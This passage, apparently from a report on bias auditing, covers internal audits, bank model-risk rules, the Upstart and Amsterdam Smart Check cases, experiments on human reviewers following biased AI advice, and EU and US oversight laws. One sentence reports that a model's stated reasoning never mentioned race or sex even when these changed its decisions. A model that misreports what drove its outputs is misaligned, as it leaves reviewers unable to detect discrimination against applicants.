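Galdón-Clavell notes that monitoring is difficult in practice because the duty falls on the vendor while the deployer holds much of the evidence. In Barcelona, TalentClue's maker would have needed the agency's shortlists to measure the gap between men and women. A vendor that sees only its software's output could monitor it for years without detecting a disparity caused by deployers' cut-offs. Galdón-Clavell would make deployers responsible for continuous evaluation, with support from independent firms. Whoever does the calculations,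 the vendor's contract with each deployer will have to specify which records the deployer sends back and how often.

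## Internal review before and during use

Continuous monitoring can detect a disparity only after it has begun to affect people. An organisation's own reviewers can examine a system before launch, when changing or abandoning it is still fairly easy. They can also see the training data, the designs the developers rejected and the reasons for each choice. At pymetrics, staff could have checked whether the company had passed over a less discriminatory alternative, which Bommasani and colleagues could not do from outside.

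However, internal reviewers work for the organisation whose product they are judging. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

### The stages of an internal audit

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed an early framework for internal audits. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and they borrowed methods from aerospace, medical devices and finance. The audit has five stages:

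1. *Scoping.* The reviewers establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which principles it has to meet. They do this before they have much contact with the system itself.
2. *Mapping.* They record who built each part, interview the engineers and start a list of the ways the system could fail.
3. *Artifact collection.* They gather the documents on the data and the model, and may require the product team to write any that are missing.
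4. *Testing.* They try to make the system fail in the ways they listed, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. *Reflection.* They compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and agree on repairs with the engineers, or advise against a launch. They also keep a file from which someone could later reconstruct the main decisions.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two imaginary products. For a photo booth that detects smiles, the reviewers might ask for more varied training photographs. For a tool that screens families for child abuse, they might stall or cancel the project, because a missed case could lead to a child's death and a false alarm could separate a family. Because both examples are invented, they show how a review would run but are not evidence that it works.

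The framework also sets no pass mark. Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity a system's results must be, and suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. An employer could write down its own threshold at the scoping stage, before there are any results. For example, it could decide that an impact ratio below 0.9 in any large job will stop the launch. Somebody must then have the power to stop it. In the framework, the auditors present their findings to the company's leaders, who remain free to launch anyway.

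### Effective challenge in banking

American banks have worked on the problem of authority for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed.

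Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on launching the model, lacks competence if they can't follow the statistics, and lacks influence if the head of lending can ignore their objections. According to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the old and new rules, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the 2011 guidance went into detail about separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers.

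Regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new text keeps effective challenge and still calls for reviewers with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. But it says a review's quality depends on its rigour rather than on the reviewers' place in the organisation, which Orrick considers a notable shift.

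The new guidance is also much less binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that announced it, states that banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, though regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. Regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old threshold was $1 billion. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so a bank that used a large language model to assess loan applications would have to rely on its general risk controls.

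For bias, the definition of model risk matters more than any of these changes. The guidance defines it as the potential for adverse financial consequences and does not mention discrimination. A bank could thoroughly validate a model that predicts defaults accurately but approves Black applicants half as often as white applicants, without ever calculating an impact ratio. Fair lending law applies separately, but the bank has to add the impact ratio test itself.

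Other organisations can still copy some of the banks' habits. Banks commonly keep an inventory of every model they use or are developing, which an organisation needs in order to know what to review. New York City's government still has no complete inventory of its own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city relies on agencies to report what they use, and some of its risk assessments are voluntary.

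Under the guidance, banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code. They can do this by comparing the model's predictions with what happened to their own customers and documenting any adjustments made to the model for their use. An employer that buys a screening tool could likewise test it on its own applicants, at its own cut-off score, before relying on the vendor's audit.

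### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

An internal team can also look for a fairer model to use instead. This is possible because different models can be about equally accurate while making their mistakes about different people. Suppose two models each misjudge 10% of loan applicants. One of them might wrongly reject far fewer Black applicants than the other. The search has four steps:

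1. Train many models, varying their settings and the combinations of inputs they use.
2. Measure each model's accuracy and each group's selection rate on the same data, which must not be the data used for training.
3. Discard models that perform too poorly or create a new disparity for another group.
4. Choose one of the remaining models, and record why the team rejected any fairer ones.

If the team compares hundreds of models and picks the one with the best impact ratio, that model's lead is probably partly luck, so the team should check it on fresh data before adopting it.

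The hardest decision is how much accuracy to give up. Developers have usually tuned the current model to maximize one measure of performance, so a fairer alternative will often score slightly worse on it. A company that requires exactly equal performance will rarely adopt an alternative, however many models it trains.

### The dispute over Upstart's lending model

A public account of such a search comes from Upstart, whose machine-learning model assesses and prices consumer loans for banks and investors. The model uses applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the findings but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a law firm, test the model as an independent monitor.

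Relman Colfax worked from outside Upstart but had much of the access an internal team would have. It examined the model's inputs, measured disparities and trained alternative models on Upstart's data. It could not test whether inputs that were harmless alone combined inside the model to stand in for race, or learn whether the applicants Upstart had rejected would have repaid their loans. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), safeguards for confidential data also made the work much slower than the same tests would have been inside a company.

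The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close substitute for race, national origin, sex or age. But Black applicants had an impact ratio below 0.9 relative to white applicants. Under the monitor's method, that did not establish a violation but triggered a search for alternative models. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two of the alternatives found with the model Upstart was using.

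| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error, on Upstart's own scale | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better, reaching at least 0.9 |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Lenders' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit figures assume that Upstart's current model predicts repayment perfectly, which it does not. Upstart would earn more fees under either alternative, while its lending partners would bear the direct losses.

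Relman Colfax considered Model 2 a viable replacement and Model 4 too inaccurate, but Upstart rejected the reasoning. To see why they disagreed, suppose a lender measures the errors of two models on five sets of past loans.

| Test set | Current model's error | Fairer model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 102 |
| 2 | 110 | 114 |
| 3 | 90 | 93 |
| 4 | 105 | 108 |
| 5 | 95 | 98 |
| Average | 100 | 103 |

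The current model's results vary so much that its average has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The fairer model's average is within 3.5 points of 100, so the monitor would treat it as performing about as well. Upstart would instead compare the models on each test set, see that the fairer one did worse every time, and conclude that it is less accurate.

Upstart's method is better for telling which model is more accurate. A difficult set of loans raises both models' errors, and comparing the models on each set separately removes that shared effect. But as the monitor pointed out, a statistically clear difference can still be too small to matter to a lender.

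Relman Colfax had some evidence for this. It trained two simpler models on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points worse, but on loans from early 2019 it was only 0.4 points worse. The test was imperfect because the monitor had used some later data to decide which inputs to remove. The monitor also found that a fairer model performed almost the same as Upstart's when predicting default alone. The gap appeared when the models also had to predict early repayment. Upstart replied that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy on both, and a 3.6% fall in expected profit could plausibly matter to them.

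The monitor's tolerance is also flawed because it depends on how much testing the lender does. Relman Colfax put the tolerance at 10 points, but at about 5 with the larger number of test sets Upstart uses. More testing would therefore reduce the acceptable loss of accuracy even if lenders' profits were unaffected.

Relman Colfax describes a better option, which some lenders already use. A lender that lets a model's performance decline by 5% after launch before rebuilding it already tolerates that loss, so it should accept the same loss for a fairer model.

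Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so it never had to decide whether to adopt Model 2. It accepted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a significant disparity brings the impact ratio below 0.9, but it planned to use its newest search technique mainly when the ratio fell below 0.8, citing the cost. Upstart maintained that it could still reduce disparities substantially under its stricter accuracy standard, but the monitor did not verify this. Relman Colfax warned that if a company's rules almost never let it adopt an alternative, even elaborate testing "risks simply becoming window-dressing".

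### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department went further than most organisations in reviewing its own system. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications to select those an investigator should examine. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

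Amsterdam opened the project to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which describes the tests in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' code and gave them the totals.

The model used 15 inputs, none of which explicitly stated an applicant's sex or ethnicity. The city had trained it on past investigations and then tried it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

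| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

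It then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to the others, and it did the reverse among those who had not. This nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap between full-time parents who had done nothing wrong and other applicants, who were already less likely to be flagged.

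From June to August 2023, the city used the adjusted model on all incoming applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the earlier bias. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Using the model led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to find a problem than the ones caseworkers had chosen.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations partly to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The pilot lasted only three months, so chance may account for some of it. The model had also completely replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city had no current human decisions to compare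 it with. Leaving a random sample of applications to caseworkers would have allowed that comparison.

The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that the whole project ended in autumn 2024.

Amsterdam's review of Smart Check was arguably a success, because it stopped a biased system after three months. The city had chosen a measure of fairness, checked it on live decisions and acted on the result. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code designed to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam spent hundreds of thousands of euros on Smart Check, far less than the €61 million compensation plan that followed DUO's fraud checks.

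Critics can answer that the city took about five years to reach a conclusion others had urged earlier. When the city consulted a council of welfare recipients, the council sharply criticised the project. By the time the city stopped the project, real applicants had been investigated on the model's mistaken recommendations. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

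Both readings are partly right. The city tested the model's fairness carefully and acted on what it found, but it left until last whether a model could choose cases better than caseworkers did. A small trial run alongside the caseworkers, with no consequences for applicants and an accuracy target set beforehand, might have answered that question earlier and more cheaply.

### How common internal checks are

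Few organisations review their systems as thoroughly as Amsterdam did. Some of the best figures come from American hospitals, which use predictive models for tasks such as identifying high-risk patients. The University of Minnesota describes a study of 2,425 hospitals that answered a national survey in 2023. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy using their own data, but only 44% had evaluated them for bias this way.

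Local checks matter because a model may work differently on another hospital's patients. Hospitals were more likely to run these checks if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger hospital systems or had built their own models, according to Healthcare Dive. Poorer hospitals therefore relied more on vendors' assurances.

In the 2024 survey, 57% of hospitals with predictive models reported checking all or most of them for bias, up from 44% a year earlier. But 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital checked for bias. The figures are also self-reported, and they show little about how thorough the checks were or whether anyone acted on them.

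Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), and their findings help explain the gaps. Teams often lacked the demographic data they needed to compare groups. Many wanted help collecting better data, while researchers had concentrated on algorithms for removing bias.

*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio et al., 2022) reports similar problems, based on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners at three technology companies. The practitioners had trouble choosing measures, deciding which groups to compare and finding suitable data. Commercial pressure also led teams to put customers' wishes ahead of the needs of marginalised groups.

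Developers are also short of time. Verma and colleagues report that those working on several projects at once often regard documentation as optional. A later reviewer may then have no record of where the training data came from or why the team chose one model over another.

Authority may be the hardest thing for internal reviewers to obtain. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and numerical targets, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. The paper describes the companies' policies and practices as decoupled, the term Meyer and Rowan used in 1977. Workers who raised concerns did so at considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.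 Few people in that position could provide effective challenge, however well they understood the model.

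## Whether human reviewers catch biased recommendations

Employers and public agencies often defend an automated system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. How much bias that person can correct depends on what they can see and do.

In the earlier example, software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. It would still reject 50 women at the men's rate, so the gap accounts for only 10 of the 60 rejections of women. A recruiter who reads one rejected woman's file can't tell whether she would have advanced at the men's rate. The disparity appears only when someone counts results across many cases, and most reviewers see one case at a time.

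A reviewer also needs enough time to read the file, knowledge of the mistakes the system tends to make, and the authority to overrule it. Having information the system lacks helps too, because someone with the same facts has little basis for disagreeing. The system's own explanations may not help, since the reasoning of the model Karvonen and Marks studied never mentioned race or sex, even when an applicant's race or sex changed its decision. A reviewer who reads only the files of applicants the software recommends can remove people from the list but can't add back anyone it wrongly rejected.

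### Experiments with biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would resist advice they knew to be discriminatory. The researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used sex and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out sex and nationality.

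In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic model. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how the model graded each applicant's sex and nationality.

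The professionals were no more likely to follow a fair model than a generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice did shift their choices. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic one they favoured men. The fair models did not reduce discrimination by nationality.

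Frequent disagreement with a system is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are correcting its bias. These professionals had a clear warning and complete freedom to ignore the advice, but they had no information about the applicants beyond what the generic models used. They also had a reason to follow the advice, since their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed, and most would have earned more by following the models. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the advice.

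People followed biased advice much more closely in an experiment led by the University of Washington. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited online from the general public. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men had similarly good work histories, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

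| Simulated AI advice | Share of advice favouring white candidates | Chance that participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted the AI's biased recommendations slightly when the bias was extreme and hardly at all when it was moderate. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended no white candidates. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

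The study's design made biased advice hard to resist. The four main candidates were about equally good, so following the advice didn't mean choosing a worse candidate, and each participant received advice on only three jobs, too few to reveal a pattern. The results are good evidence that bias in a system's recommendations carries over into reviewers' decisions when candidates are similarly qualified, as they often are near a cut-off score. They don't establish that reviewers would accept a recommendation for a clearly worse candidate.

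Nobody appears to have published a replication in 2026, but *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found a related effect in marking. Teachers saw student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either AI or a person. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports the results for 1,300 teachers. When the mark was too harsh, the unfairness that remained after the teachers' corrections was 22% larger if the mark carried an AI label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. If recruiters behave the same way, they will defer most to the AI errors that hurt applicants.

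### Green's argument and the evidence against it

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, anticipated some of these results in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring a reviewer can do harm by legitimising a flawed tool. An agency can adopt the tool on the assurance that someone will catch its mistakes, then blame the reviewer when nobody does. Green would require agencies, before adopting a tool, to produce evidence that people can oversee it. *Humanwashing* (2026) similarly observes that AI developers often promise a "human in the loop", although few people have examined what that oversight involves.

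But reviewers with real discretion sometimes improve on a system's recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) provides the best evidence from hiring. It analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates. Jobindex's recruiters could examine the list or skip it, and then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy.

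| Group of candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| *Vacancies where recruiters examined the list* | |
| The software's top recommendations | 0.71 |
| People recruiters contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| People recruiters found in their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |
| Everyone recruiters contacted | 0.85 |
| *Vacancies where recruiters skipped the list* | |
| Everyone recruiters contacted | 0.81 |

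Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and sex, so recruiters could not easily have added women on purpose. Closer attention may have helped, since the ratio among the software's recommendations rose from 0.65 for candidates the recruiters saw to 0.74 for those whose details they opened and 0.79 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned its bias from earlier recruiters, who could see names and photographs.

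The recruiters decided which lists to examine, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.81 may come from the kinds of vacancy involved. The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is more reliable because both figures cover the same vacancies. However, the ratios combine all occupations, and the ratio for electricians alone was only 0.59. Jobindex also doesn't know whom employers hired, and Kaya works for the company.

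Evidence from child protection suggests that reviewers can notice individual errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a risk score from a predictive model. According to the Pulitzer Center, the model alone would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported and about half of the other children. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research finding that workers reduced the racial bias by overriding mistaken recommendations.

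A technical fault also made the Allegheny tool display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They also found that workers' willingness to follow the tool did not differ by race in a way that would have added to existing disparities. The workers had heard the allegation, so they could notice when a score didn't fit it.

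*Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which only some child protection workers could see an algorithm's risk score. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. This is strong evidence that a tool can improve human decisions, but the trial did not test the tool alone, so it can't show whether the workers corrected any bias in it.

Discretion can also make disparities worse. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a case in which judges' discretion increased racial disparities in pretrial detention. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who overrode a job test's recommendations more often tended to make worse hires.

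Green's argument therefore applies to policies that merely require a reviewer, but not to every reviewer. Reviewers at Jobindex and in Allegheny County could use searches or facts that the software lacked. Neither study isolated the effect of that advantage, so experience or the nature of the work may explain the results instead.

### How to audit the reviewers

An employer can't assume that its reviewers behave like Jobindex's, so it has to measure what they do. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is easy to calculate but can mislead. In this invented example, reviewers change 10% of the recommendations for each sex.

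| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| System recommends | 100 | 80 |
| Reviewers reject despite a recommendation | 5 | 15 |
| Reviewers advance without a recommendation | 15 | 5 |
| Final number who advance | 110 | 70 |

Reviewers overrode the system at equal rates for men and women, but the impact ratio fell from 0.80 before review to 0.64 after it. Reviewers selected 15% of the men the system had rejected but only 4% of the women, and they rejected 5% of the men it had recommended but 19% of the women. An auditor should therefore report overrides in each direction separately.

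Comparing the impact ratio before and after review is the most direct test of whether oversight reduces a disparity. If the gap widens after review, the reviewers aren't necessarily biased, because they may know something relevant about the applicants. Someone has to read a sample of the overrides to find out, which is why Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing them. This only works if reviewers write down their reasons, and Galdón-Clavell found that Barcelona Activa's analysts did not.

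The time reviewers spend on each case can reveal that oversight is only nominal. A reviewer who clears 300 applications an hour spends 12 seconds on each, too little to read a résumé. A long review time is weaker evidence of real oversight, since a file can sit open on a screen unread.

An auditor can measure whether reviewers catch errors by adding fictitious applications with recommendations known to be wrong, much as Goulas and colleagues did with marks, and counting how many the reviewers correct. The applications should come in matched pairs. If reviewers correct 80% of wrongful rejections for men and 60% for women, the auditor needs about 80 test cases for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One reviewer may take months to see that many, so testing a whole team is more practical. The auditor can also test whether anyone notices a pattern by planting a disparity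 across a batch of cases in which each recommendation looks reasonable on its own.

Some reviewers should also assess the same cases without seeing the system's advice. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends this comparison and a check on whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups than for others. The employer should repeat the tests after an upgrade, because a better system can make people less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel".

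### What the EU and Colorado require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises the article, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically), interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. For hiring systems, these duties apply from December 2027.

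*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that "effective" oversight requires more than a person's presence, but acknowledges that it is hard to say how effective oversight must be. The duties described above do not include a minimum override rate. A vendor could probably comply with Article 14 even if a customer's reviewer approved everything, provided the system let the reviewer understand and override its recommendations. The deployer would be in a weaker position if the reviewer lacked training or authority. But if a trained reviewer with full authority approved every recommendation, that alone would not prove a breach, because the recommendations might all be sound. It would be much better evidence of ineffective oversight if the reviewer approved a series of errors planted as a test.

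The Act also requires little on automation bias, only that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had a more specific warning, and the generic models still changed their choices. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a more demanding checklist, which includes whether more than one person oversees each case and whether the system presents alternatives instead of a single prediction.

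Colorado's law of May 2026 gives the person affected a right to human review. It covers decisions that automated technology "materially influences", which Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains as any more than trivial use of the technology's output. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says that people who receive an adverse decision can obtain human review and reconsideration "in some cases". The state's attorney general must make rules before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and these could clarify what makes a human review "meaningful".

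A reviewer who upheld every decision might comply if they had read each file, but if they never opened the files, they would hardly have reconsidered anything. Review on request is also a weak remedy for a disparity, however careful the reviewer is. If 6 of the 60 rejected women in the first example asked for a review, on average only one would be among the 10 whom the software would have advanced if it had selected women at the men's rate. Correctly identifying her would raise the number of women who advance only from 40 to 41.

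## What follows when an audit finds a disparity

A disparity an audit finds will continue until someone acts on it. Amsterdam withdrew its welfare model, the Dutch government compensated students after DUO's fraud checks, and Meta changed how it delivers housing adverts after the Justice Department sued. New York's law leaves the response to the employer, and the city has done little to enforce even the duty to publish audit results.

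### Publicity

The best measurements of what publicity can achieve are from 2017 and 2018 and concern face analysis rather than hiring. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, one each from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. The researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

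Overall, the programs labelled 88% to 94% of the faces correctly, but their error rates were 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women and below 1% for lighter-skinned men.

The researchers sent the companies the paper in December 2017 with the company names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies the first study had not covered, Amazon and Kairos.

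| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first study released new versions within seven months. Error rates for lighter-skinned men were already near zero and barely changed, so the gaps narrowed because the programs got better at labelling darker-skinned women.

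The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos suggest that being named made a difference. But nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The named companies could also have tuned their programs to this kind of photograph. They did not have the researchers' photographs, but the paper explained how to assemble a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. This was far below the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini found, because IBM counted only the faces its program classified with at least 99% confidence.

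Improvement on one task is also weak evidence of improvement on others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. When the algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

Publicity may work less well on hiring software. The face-analysis companies had a commercial reason to fix the disparity, because doing so also reduced their overall error rates, and customers could compare rival products on the same photographs. An employer that publishes a low impact ratio risks a lawsuit, and a fairer model may cost it money, as Upstart argued about lending.

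Among the audited companies, IBM left the facial recognition market in June 2020, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police. Campaigners had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years, but these decisions came during protests over racism and policing, so it is impossible to tell how much the audit contributed.

### The incentive not to look

A company that tests its own software creates evidence that could be used against it. In an American lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant records during a stage called discovery. A spreadsheet showing that the company knew about an impact ratio of 0.6 would be very useful to the people suing it.

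Not testing software for disparities can be the cheapest choice for an employer, even if testing is free. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employer's software has a disparity that would cost $200,000 to repair, and losing a lawsuit over it would cost $2 million. If the employer never tests, it has a 5% chance of being sued and losing, an expected cost of $100,000. If it tests and repairs the software, the chance rises to 10% because the test proves that earlier applicants faced a disparity, and the expected cost, including the repair, is $400,000. If it tests and does nothing, the chance is 30% and the expected cost is $600,000.

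A company can reduce this risk by testing under legal privilege. Its lawyers commission the audit so that they can give legal advice, and because such advice is confidential, opponents usually can't obtain the report. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so if the company kept the applicants' records, an opponent can still demand them and repeat the calculation. A company that wants to use the audit in its defence will usually have to give up the privilege, and it can't normally reveal the favourable parts and withhold the rest.

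The case for privilege is that people speak more frankly about a bad result when they don't expect their words to be read out in court. A company that would never commission a public audit may commission a privileged one and repair its model afterwards. But applicants, regulators and other employers that use the same software learn nothing from such an audit, and outsiders can't check whether the company made the repair.

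### Safe harbours and testing as evidence

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequence if it meets certain conditions. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the state replaced before it took effect, came close to offering one. According to Goodwin, the law required deployers to use reasonable care, which they could demonstrate by maintaining a risk management programme that followed a federal framework. This would have rewarded companies for having a procedure, regardless of their impact ratios.

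Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can keep the results of a self-test privileged if it takes appropriate corrective action when the test shows a likely violation. But the test must produce new information, as a matched-pair test with fictitious borrowers does, so a lender that calculates impact ratios from its existing loan files gets no protection under this rule.

Connecticut and California take another approach, in which testing counts as evidence but does not guarantee an outcome. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a court or the state's human rights commission hearing an employment discrimination complaint may consider the employer's anti-bias testing. It can look at how good, effective, recent and broad the testing was, the results and how the employer responded. The auditing firm BABL AI notes that California's employment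 regulations, in effect since October 2025, apply the same framework.

This approach can reverse the incentive in the earlier example. Suppose courts hold a failure to test against employers, raising the chance of losing to 20% for an employer that never tested, and give credit for prompt repair, lowering the chance to 5% for one that tested and quickly fixed the problem. The expected costs are $400,000 without testing and $300,000 with it. The rule also gives employers a reason to test well, because a court that looks at an audit's date and scope should give little weight to a two-year-old audit that pooled every job.

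Employers can object that the protection is too uncertain to rely on. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, notes that Connecticut's commission may weigh the evidence but does not have to. Careful testing is also not a defense by itself against a claim of adverse impact, though it can help an employer show that it looked for a less discriminatory alternative. An employer that found a disparity and could not afford to fix it would be worse off than if it had not tested.

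Civil rights groups have reason to worry about the opposite mistake, that a judge with no statistical training could accept an audit certificate at face value, as Edelman thought judges had done with equal-opportunity offices. The wording in Connecticut and California at least directs attention to the audit's results and the response to them. No published study appears to show whether California's rule, in force for only 14 months, has led employers to test more.

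On balance, the rule seems better than a safe harbour based on procedure, because an employer can't earn credit just by having a programme. The lending rule makes protection depend on corrective action, a feature worth copying.

### The law in December 2026

None of the American laws in the table makes an employer fix a disparity just because an audit has found one.

| Law | Requires a bias audit | Who can act on a violation | In effect |
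|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, every year | The city | July 2023 |
| California, employment regulations | No | The state and individuals | October 2025 |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | No | The attorney general for missing notices, the state commission and courts for discrimination | October 2026, with notices to applicants from October 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No | The attorney general, plus individuals under older discrimination law | January 2027 |

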